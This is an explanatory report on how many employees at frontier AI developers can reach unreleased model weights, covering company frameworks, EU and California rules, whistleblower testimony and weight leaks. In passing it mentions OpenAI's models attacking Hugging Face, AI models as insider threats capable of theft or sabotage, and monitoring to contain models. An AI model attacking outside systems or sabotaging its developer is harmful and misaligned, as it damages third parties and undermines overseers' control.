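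The increase from one visible redaction to six may mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, or that it wrote about known weaknesses more frankly in the private version. A redacted caveat might be minor, such as a delay in extending a control to a new data centre, or it might exempt a whole team. An outsider therefore can't assume that the list of ten describes what each control achieves for every employee.

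An independent reviewer with the full text could judge the caveats without publishing them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of a risk report. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not requested a review of the August edition by the time it was published.

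In August, Anthropic's protections still left two groups out of scope: sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use newly discovered software flaws. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no frontier AI developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping these two groups. Its admission about itself is credible, because the company gains little by exaggerating its own weakness. Its claim about competitors deserves more caution, because Anthropic cannot inspect their permission systems and its own gap looks better if everyone else has it too. Still, the claim is consistent with Thiergart's 2025 estimate that most frontier developers were only just moving towards SL3.

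Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It is also restricting other ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly and making it harder to train imitations on Claude's answers. That makes it more attractive to steal the weights or recruit someone who can reach them.

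### Fewer standing accounts

Anthropic has been trying to reduce standing access since at least October 2024. In non-binding plans from that month, it proposed using multi-person approval and code review "to remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". Staff would get temporary access, and only the access their work required. Anthropic also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights, so that some researchers wouldn't need to request it.

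The work was unfinished eighteen months later. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its systems, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic wrote in August that this had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, so some accounts must still have had such access that spring. This does not necessarily mean that the 2024 plan had failed, because an account may have standing access to a system without being able to read the weights in it, and some of the accounts may have had access only to systems with customer data.

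Anthropic did not say how many accounts there were before or after the reduction. Those figures would not show how many people had access, because one engineer may hold several accounts and several engineers may be able to control one automated account. The reduction also does not necessarily shrink the group outside ASL-3's protections. An engineer who loses standing access but may still request temporary access remains a sophisticated insider by Anthropic's definition, though she now has to ask a colleague first.

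Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Anthropic gave three reasons: its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its internal use of autonomous AI agents had outgrown the usual methods of access control and monitoring, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

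In the longer term, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both people and AI models, according to the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This monitoring would not reduce the number of employees who can reach the weights, but it could make a theft or a secret change to a model harder to hide. The policy also mentions experimental projects, launched by April, to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. These plans come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out.

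Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole. It argues that once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe. This standard covers theft, secret changes to a model, and the use of internal tools with fewer restrictions. It would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unconditionally on its own. Its current protections exclude sophisticated insiders, which under its definition include a chief executive who can request access to the weights.

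## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others disclose, and what must they disclose?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frontier developers publish less than Anthropic about which employees can reach their models' weights. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to stored weights, and Google has a team that looks for insiders who abuse their positions. But none of the companies' safety frameworks says how many people have access, and the main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States do not require them to publish the number.

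### OpenAI's approvals and tents

OpenAI employees request access to stored model weights through AccessManager, an internal service that OpenAI described in June 2024. Each resource has its own policy on who can approve a request and how strict the process is. For storage that contains weights, OpenAI requires "multi-party approval", but it does not say whether this means two approvers or the applicant and one colleague. With two approvers, an engineer who wanted to steal a model would have to deceive or recruit two people instead of one.

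In the same post, OpenAI wrote that researchers need flexibility and that it is sometimes "vital to allow exceptions" if other controls make up for them. It gave no examples, but an exception might let a team bypass a network restriction that breaks its experiment, or let someone open weights without the usual approvals. Anthropic also had exceptions to its controls in 2025, so at both companies the written rules may not apply to everyone.

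The G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, has a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to OECD (2025), which analysed the answers. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it grants access to unreleased weights "only to individuals whose roles require it". Hundreds of roles might still require access under this rule, because training a frontier model takes many teams. OpenAI also has a dedicated insider-threat team, and outside auditors review its security at least once a year.

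Three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, citing several unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises that report, OpenAI was developing projects in "tents", where only employees admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI had already used this system for o1, a model it developed in 2024. It also introduced fingerprint scans at the doors of sensitive labs and disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks.

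Tents are a form of compartmentalisation that reduces how many people can reach a project, but not necessarily how much each of them can reach. One source told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", although OpenAI later began to give people access only to the parts they needed. If everyone in a tent had everything, then everyone in it could have copied the weights, but SiliconANGLE doesn't give the size of any tent.

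OpenAI reportedly sped up its tightening of security after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had allegedly learned from ChatGPT's output. Limiting employees' access to information would not have prevented this, because anyone who uses ChatGPT can collect its answers. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any single incident, as Design & Reuse, an electronics industry site, also reported.

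OpenAI changed its research systems again in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reconfigured them to "reduce standing privileges", among other things. But automated services also have privileges, and most of the changes in that post are meant to contain AI models and compromised programs, so the reconfiguration may have removed standing access from many employees or from hardly any. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is also mainly about containing and monitoring models.

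### OpenAI's legal commitments

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It lists multi-party approval, multi-factor login and detailed logging as examples of the company's controls on unreleased weights. Only authorised personnel may reach the weights through an interface, and OpenAI regularly reviews these permissions. The company also screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors its systems for unusual activity.

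In 2024, OpenAI wrote that access to stored weights "requires" multi-party approval. The framework's wording is a little weaker, mentioning such approval only as an example of a control. OpenAI's practice may not have changed. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, which gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to avoid firm promises in it.

OpenAI has made governments a broader promise in a security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building AI infrastructure with them. It says it will maintain "explicit and continuous oversight" of all personnel with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models. To do so, it must know who those people are, so it could presumably count those with authorised access, even if it can't be sure how many have effective access.

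OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It responded by isolating the programs that run Astra more strictly and monitoring the model's actions more. Its August post mentions no new limit on how many employees could reach the model's weights.

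### Google's answer to a direct question

In the April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind acknowledged that many people can reach its weights but did not say how many. It also stated a goal of reducing the number who can reach them alone, which suggests that some employees still could at the time.

Google disclosed less when it answered the G7's questions that month. One question was how a company protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". Google replied in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it develops, trains and stores its frontier models on its own infrastructure, with support from central security teams, and that a dedicated team handles insider threats and abuse. The company did not explain how an employee gets permission to open the weights, or whether a second person must approve.

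Google may well have stricter rules than it describes. It says it was the first company to introduce zero-trust architecture, in which being on the company network does not by itself give anyone access to anything. That should make it easier to restrict the weights to a small group, but Google could also use it to give thousands of people access.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a major cyberattack. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. RAND limits the number of people with access only from SL3 up, so a Google model that could help make a biological weapon would not need such a limit unless it could also greatly accelerate AI research. Even at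 SL3 and above, Google recommends only that security be broadly in line with RAND's levels, which doesn't commit it to RAND's maximum numbers.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers

Meta and Microsoft have described which groups should have access. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, only a core research team could use a model too dangerous to release, and only a small number of experts could use one with critical risk. Microsoft's framework from the same month would restrict the weights of its most capable models to core researchers and to safety and security teams.

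"Core" has no fixed size, so these groups may be larger than they sound. At Northmere, the invented company, it could mean the 40 people with standing access to the weights or all 220 who can start a training job. Microsoft's wording does show that staff outside research would have access, since safety and security teams need to test the models.

Amazon's and xAI's 2025 frameworks are vaguer about employees. Amazon promises to protect weights from unauthorised access. xAI aims to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker. A disgruntled engineer fits that description, but outsiders cannot tell from this aim whether the engineer needs anyone's approval to open the weights.

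Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, as Meta has. Anyone can copy published weights, so the number of employees with access no longer affects the risk of theft. That number still matters before publication, when an employee could leak the model early or secretly alter it. It also matters for unpublished models and for the versions a company runs for its own customers. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks researchers graded in 2025.

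| Developer | Document and date | Stated control on staff access | Number of people given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Post on research infrastructure, June 2024 | Multi-party approval, and permission expires | No |
| OpenAI | Answers to the G7, April 2025 | Only people whose roles require access | No |
| OpenAI | Governance framework, undated | Multi-party approval (as an example), regular reviews, screening | No |
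| Google | Answers to the G7, April 2025 | Dedicated insider-threat team | No |
| Google DeepMind | Safety framework, September 2025 | RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model | No |
| Meta | Safety framework, February 2025 | Core research team or a few experts, for dangerous models | No |
| Microsoft | Safety framework, February 2025 | Core research, safety and security teams | No |
| Amazon | Safety framework, February 2025 | Protection from unauthorised access | No |
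| xAI | Safety framework, August 2025 | Protection from theft by non-state attackers | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None among those graded in 2025 | None | No |

### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks they create. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter contains the most detailed official rules on insiders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

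The code requires signatories to protect unreleased weights against insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that this includes protecting them against theft or sabotage by AI models themselves. Signatories should check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have access to the weights or might reasonably obtain it, including those who can change the weights. They should also give access only to people who need it, and review these permissions at least every six months. A company may use other measures if they work equally well. The duty to protect weights continues until the company publishes or securely deletes them, so it also covers retired models that the company has kept.

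The code also recommends limiting how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that the company has not hardened. A hardened interface might restrict how much data it returns, as in RAND's output-limited access. Unlike RAND, the code sets no maximum number of people, so a company that cut the group from 900 to 800 could say it had limited the number.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, receives a description of all the security measures a signatory has put in place. The public sees at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive details. OpenAI's governance framework is one such summary, and its security section uses the same main headings as the code. In it, OpenAI states that only authorised personnel may use interfaces to the weights. It does not state whether it limits their number, though it may have given the AI Office more detail.

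### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Developers can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

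The frameworks must also explain how a company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The company sends the state a summary of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see this summary. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither state sets a minimum standard for security. As *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains, a developer has to describe its own plan and then follow it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This puts companies that make precise promises at greater risk of a fine. If a company promises two approvals for every request, it breaks that promise as soon as one employee opens the weights alone, while a breach of "appropriate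 access controls" would be much harder to prove.

The rules on reporting thefts are also weaker in California than in Europe. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied a model and no one was killed or injured as a result, the company would not have to tell the state under this rule. Signatories of the European code should report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days.

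### How specific are the companies' promises?

California enforces whatever a company has written in its framework, so the wording matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

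Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Protection against theft of weights falls under "risk treatment", where the median was 21 per cent. That category also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

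The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what the companies do. A company with strict controls would score badly if it kept them secret. The criteria are also demanding because they come from industries with decades of experience. The weights of a company that scores 21 per cent on risk treatment may therefore still be well protected, but outsiders can't tell from its framework how well.

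Some findings help explain why outsiders learn so little about staff access. Companies often used phrases such as "as appropriate", which let them decide later what to do. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether people with permission to open the weights still need it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies' actual security at roughly RAND's SL3, which is higher than Thiergart's estimate of May 2025. The companies may have improved since then, but the commentary gives little evidence for its estimate and does not discuss SL3's limits on how many people can have access. Its examples of progress at Anthropic are a restriction on which programs can run and a limit on outgoing data. It also criticises the companies' policies as vague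 about what extra protection they would give to dangerous models that only their own staff use.

### Should companies report the number in confidence?

The most specific proposal for disclosing how many people have access comes from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published in April 2026. They want companies to tell regulators approximately how many employees and contractors have access to their riskiest internal models. They suggest separate counts for people who can use a model, fine-tune it (train it further), reach its weights, or use versions with weaker safety filters. The count for weights would include retired but highly capable models.

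The guide also calls for context to help a regulator interpret the numbers. Each company would describe its background checks, report violations of its security rules and, where the law allows, say how many people it had flagged as possible risks. It would also test its defences against an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service. It would update its report at least every three months, and within 14 days if a change had undermined its earlier case that a model was safe to use internally. It would have to explain anything it left out.

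Northmere might report that 1,000 people can use its new model, 220 can train it further and 150 can reach its weights. The guide does not say whether to count people who are allowed to request access but don't currently have it. Without them, Northmere could report that 55 people can reach the weights, or 40 if it filed the report at night when nobody had temporary permission. None of these counts would include the 350 people who could open the forgotten backup folder. A regulator would learn about them only if Northmere's security tests had found the folder.

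The guide recommends that companies send all this information to regulators in a confidential annex. It argues that a malicious insider could use a detailed account of a company's defences to get around them, which is also why companies rarely publish the results of security tests. This is convincing for many of the details. An engineer who knew which transfers set off an alarm could avoid them, and a spy who had read the vetting rules could prepare a false background that satisfied them.

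This argument is much less convincing for the number of people with access. The guide's own examples of dangerous information are the criteria for granting access, monitoring methods and the staff vetting process. If Google announced that 400 people could reach its weights, a thief would not learn who they were or how to get past the controls. Intelligence services can already identify many people who are likely to have access, because AI companies' technical reports often list hundreds of contributors and because employees describe their jobs online.

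Small numbers may be more sensitive. If Northmere revealed that only six people could each change its live product alone, a spy would know they were worth identifying. Companies could avoid this by publishing ranges, such as "fewer than 50" or "200 to 500", and leaving exact figures for the annex. A range would still show whether a company was near RAND's limits and whether the group was growing.

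Publishing a range would also let more people check it. A regulator may not have enough staff to examine every annex, and according to the guide, reports are only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess them. Employees never see the annexes, but they would notice if their company published an obviously wrong figure, and some might say so.

The main danger of publishing the number of people with access is that companies would reduce the number without reducing the risk. A company could announce a large reduction after only moving people from standing to time-limited access. It might also remove safety researchers first, because customers would notice a delayed product sooner than a missing safety test. A common definition, for example one that counts everyone who has access or may request it, would prevent some of this. Regulators could then use the confidential details to check that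 companies had applied the definition honestly.

Companies already publish some security figures that make them look careful, such as the share of Anthropic's employees who work on security. Disclosing that many people can reach model weights and training systems could make a company look careless, even if its competitors give access to more people. A company is therefore unlikely to be the first to publish its number unless it is unusually low. A rule that required all companies to publish at the same time would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing.

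## What have current and former employees said?

AI companies rarely publish how many people can reach their models, but some employees have described the companies' security. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate in 2024 that flaws in the company's systems would have let hundreds of engineers steal GPT-4. Most of the other accounts are also about OpenAI, but they mainly cover its code, research notes and managers' priorities, and reveal little about who could copy the weights.

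### Saunders on GPT-4

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes long periods when vulnerabilities at OpenAI would have allowed "me or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders submitted the testimony to a Senate subcommittee for a hearing on 17 September 2024.

Saunders was describing effective access, not authorised access. OpenAI's controls were meant to stop these engineers but had flaws. He didn't say in his testimony how many people had permission to open GPT-4's weights, and the number may have been far smaller. At Northmere, the invented company, his "hundreds" would correspond to the 350 people who could open the forgotten backup folder, not the 150 who have permission or may request it.

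The testimony covers Saunders's three years at OpenAI. Posting on a forum as William S, he wrote that he joined in 2021 and resigned on 15 February 2024. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so at least one of the periods he described must have fallen between then and his resignation. He did not say how long the periods lasted or whether any flaws remained when he left.

Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control, and later managed four people who studied the inner workings of language models. Such work often requires the weights, so he probably knew OpenAI's access controls from daily use. But he did not work in security, and did not explain how he learned of the flaws or arrived at "hundreds". He may have seen a list of accounts, or assumed that most engineers could do whatever he could.

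Saunders's sworn spoken testimony differs from the written version by one word. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he refers to "hundreds of other employees", which could include recruiters and sales staff. The written wording is probably more reliable because he had time to choose it.

If nobody took GPT-4 during those periods, Nevo's example of employees who are each 98 per cent reliable looks too pessimistic for OpenAI. Suppose that "hundreds" means 300. The chance that all 300 are reliable is

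0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 400. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it is about 74 per cent. But many of the engineers may not have known about the flaws, in which case OpenAI was relying on their ignorance as well as their honesty.

Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, and he doubted that it would be ready in time for much more capable systems. OpenAI had already described AccessManager, its service for approving access to weights, in June 2024, four months after he left. The service may have been a real improvement, but a written approval rule doesn't stop someone who can bypass it. Saunders's testimony is strong evidence that effective access to OpenAI's best models was once very wide, because it is specific and he risked prosecution if he lied. It doesn't establish how wide that access has been since February 2024.

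### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without ties to a government. The hacker apparently did not get training data or algorithms either.

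While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to protect weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. After a major security incident, he also sent the memo to the board. He says human resources then gave him a formal warning and called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*.

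OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and they disagree about why. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He denied that it contained sensitive information and said OpenAI had told him that his memo to the board was another reason for the firing. OpenAI told the New York Times that the firing had nothing to do with the memo, according to Fortune (2024).

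Woo and Palazzolo described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI's leaders may have distrusted Aschenbrenner for that reason too, and he may have judged them more harshly after they fired him. But he wrote the memo while he still worked there, so his dismissal cannot explain his opinion of the company's security.

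Aschenbrenner's account is weaker evidence about staff access than Saunders's because his quoted criticism is about foreign spies and he did not say how many colleagues could reach the weights. Reports also differ on his job, with Fortune calling him a technical programme manager and Woo and Palazzolo calling him a researcher on a safety team. The hacker who broke into the forum could read about OpenAI's technology but does not seem to have reached a model, which fits RAND's view that companies find it harder to confine knowledge than weights.

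### Anthropic's first security team

Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he recalled that for a time he and Ben Mann were the only members of the security team, both part-time, with help from a few other people. He remembered it as "a very nervous place to be emotionally", because he thought the company was nowhere near ready for attacks by states.

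When Ladish gave the talk in February 2024, Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google. Anthropic planned to double the team soon. Ladish had left the company more than a year earlier, so his later figures are those of an informed outsider.

Ladish did not say how many people could open Anthropic's weights in 2022. Two part-time staff could hardly have checked every permission or searched for stray copies, so actual access may have been much wider than the company intended. But Anthropic was small then and had not yet released Claude to the public, so fewer people could have abused any gap. A larger team can supervise permissions better, although the staff who administer the permission system often have broad access themselves.

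In the same talk, Ladish estimated that most AI companies were between RAND's SL2 and SL3. He called this an informed guess, and it is more than a year older than Thiergart's similar estimate of May 2025. He also guessed that SL5 would cost a company about a third of its total budget. He wanted governments to help because few companies would pay that unless their competitors did too. Ladish now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, so he has a professional interest in persuading people that the risk is serious.

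### OpenAI's shared repository

Reuters published the most detailed account of access inside OpenAI on 3 November 2026, and AsiaOne ran it a day later as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that some employees had complained about its security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Reuters did not name the five people or give their jobs, so readers can't tell what each of them could have seen.

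According to these sources, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared collection of files, called a monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. For instance, an engineer who worked on ChatGPT's payment page might have been able to read code for a research project. The monorepo's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves in the past, but AI agents can now search it for them.

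OpenAI disputed parts of this account and said it had already dealt with others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the investigation, includes Reuters's description of the internal testing tools.

| What the sources described | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls |
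| The shared repository held most of the company's code | It does not hold all the code, or the model weights |
| Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, where many staff could find it | The company has restricted access to sensitive work |
| Researchers changed internal testing tools without regular security reviews | The company now reviews these tools periodically |
| Controls were so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive information fairly easily | The company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states |

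Most of these replies are compatible with what the sources described, because the sources were largely talking about the past and OpenAI about the present. OpenAI's statement that it "now" reviews its tools implies that it didn't always do so. One of the five sources also agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. The two sides differ more on how much the shared repository revealed, since OpenAI said that it doesn't contain critical details of its models.

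The part of OpenAI's reply about weights matters most, because someone who copies only the code doesn't have a working model. The details Reuters published don't show that everyone who could read the shared code could also open the weights. OpenAI's reply doesn't show that few people could, because a company can store weights separately and still give hundreds of people access. The reply also doesn't contradict Saunders, who said that OpenAI had access controls but that staff could have got around them.

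Outside researchers have confirmed that one employee's account could give access to the shared repository. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how the security company Hacktron compromised employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one to reach the repository. The researchers proposed one harmless change to show they had got in, then stopped without reading the source code. They believed the connected services could have exposed a huge amount, including staff messages and emails, but did not test how much further they could go. This supports the sources' description of the repository but is not evidence that the same account could have reached the weights.

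Reuters also reported, citing one source, that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive responsible for product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve the company's security infrastructure. OpenAI said that 25 per cent of its "product" engineers had taken part in a security sprint to find and fix weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The two accounts probably describe the same effort.

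A quarter of these engineers is a large share, but neither Reuters nor OpenAI said how many that was, so it can't be compared with the roughly 150 product engineers Anthropic moved that year. It's also unclear how much of the work concerned employees' permissions. The sprint came soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the engineers may have spent much of their time containing AI models or fixing software flaws. On 2 November, the day before the Reuters report, OpenAI announced another sprint with outside researchers and said it would more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws.

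### Warnings about tests, and the cost of controls

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring and securing its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw their emails and described them in an article that Business Standard ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI told The New York Times that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times (2026).

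The employees wrote these emails before anyone knew how the tests would end, so the emails are better evidence of what they told management than later recollections would be. But the warning was about AI models under test, not how many people could reach them. It is relevant to staff access mainly because it suggests how OpenAI's leaders weighed security against a release date.

Saunders had described the same preference at the Senate hearing two years earlier, saying that OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. DePue was writing about AI leaders in general, so the problem may not be limited to OpenAI.

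Researchers also have good reasons to want broad access. An engineer might trace a fault in an hour if she can search all of the company's code, but lose a day if she has to ask another team for permission. Reuters's sources said more controls could take up engineers' time and slow their work. According to EconoTimes, Reuters also noted that relatively open research practices help AI companies recruit people and encourage creative work. A company that restricted access too much might lose researchers to a competitor.

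Even so, access to some projects has become tighter, as with OpenAI's "tent" for its o1 model. The New York Times wrote in July 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already locking down their technical operations (republished in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). OpenAI could restrict a new model to a small group while leaving most of its code open to many engineers, so an employee who complained of lax security and one who complained of being shut out could both have been right.

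### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who are unhappy with a company's security are more likely to talk about it. Saunders resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions. His former manager, Jan Leike, wrote when he left for Anthropic that AI developers should spend much more of their effort on security and safety. An engineer has little reason to contact a journalist if she thinks her permissions are about right, or if she has far too much access but finds it convenient. Security staff can see the permission records, but Ladish is the only former employee named here who worked in security.

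Saunders also asked Congress to require outside testing of AI models and to legally protect whistleblowers, and alarming testimony strengthened his case. METR's *William Saunders* lists him as a former employee of METR, a nonprofit that does such testing, where he worked after OpenAI. OpenAI has a strong motive to reassure people, since Reuters reported that both it and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public.

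Confidentiality agreements have probably kept some employees from speaking publicly. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, which for many would have been a large part of their pay. OpenAI dropped this practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it. The public record of its security before then may therefore omit serious problems that former employees saw.

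Employees may still hesitate to speak up. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A company has to enforce such rules to protect its models, but enforcement can also discourage an employee from telling a reporter that too many colleagues can open the weights.

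The accounts are also mostly about OpenAI, which has had many public departures and gets a lot of attention from journalists, so they don't show that its security was the worst. Former employees of Google and Meta testified alongside Saunders, but about other subjects, such as elections, deepfakes and the treatment of safety teams. The clearest comment from Google DeepMind's staff is the admission by Shah and colleagues that many people have access. It is credible because employees writing with their employer's approval have little reason to exaggerate such a problem.

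In 2024, the law gave little protection to anyone who wanted to say more. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators it was unclear whether whistleblower laws applied to AI companies' most worrying practices, because many of those practices were legal. Letting a thousand employees copy a model's weights would be one such practice. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

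Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies had gone further in an open letter that year, asking for the right to raise concerns in public as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets. A company might well claim that the number of people with access to its weights is a trade secret. The signatories also accepted that, once a company had a proper anonymous channel to its board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should try it before disclosing confidential information to the public. Under those principles, a regulator might learn the number from an employee long before the public did.

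## What do thefts, leaks and spying cases show about who could reach what?

As of early December 2026, no court, company or government has publicly confirmed that an employee stole the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). The best-known leaks of weights began with copies that developers had already shared with outsiders. Prosecutors and former employers have accused several AI company employees of taking confidential documents, product files or recordings of meetings. The cases therefore show more about who could reach a company's internal information than about who could reach its models.

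### Weights that leaked from outside the company

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers at universities, public bodies and companies who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download it. Meta did not name a culprit, but James Vincent reported in The Verge that the company acknowledged some people had tried to get around its approval process.

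Many outsiders could get a copy of LLaMA, so there is no particular reason to suspect that an employee leaked it, though one could have. Meta said in July 2023 that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the model. It did not say how many it had approved, and many of the requests probably came after the leak.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said Mistral had distributed the model quite openly, but did not say how many customers had it.

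Both models were also small enough to share easily. The largest LLaMA model was about 130 gigabytes, and the leaked, compressed copy of Miqu was less than 50. Today's leading models are several terabytes. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls stealing a file of that size "non-trivial but possible".

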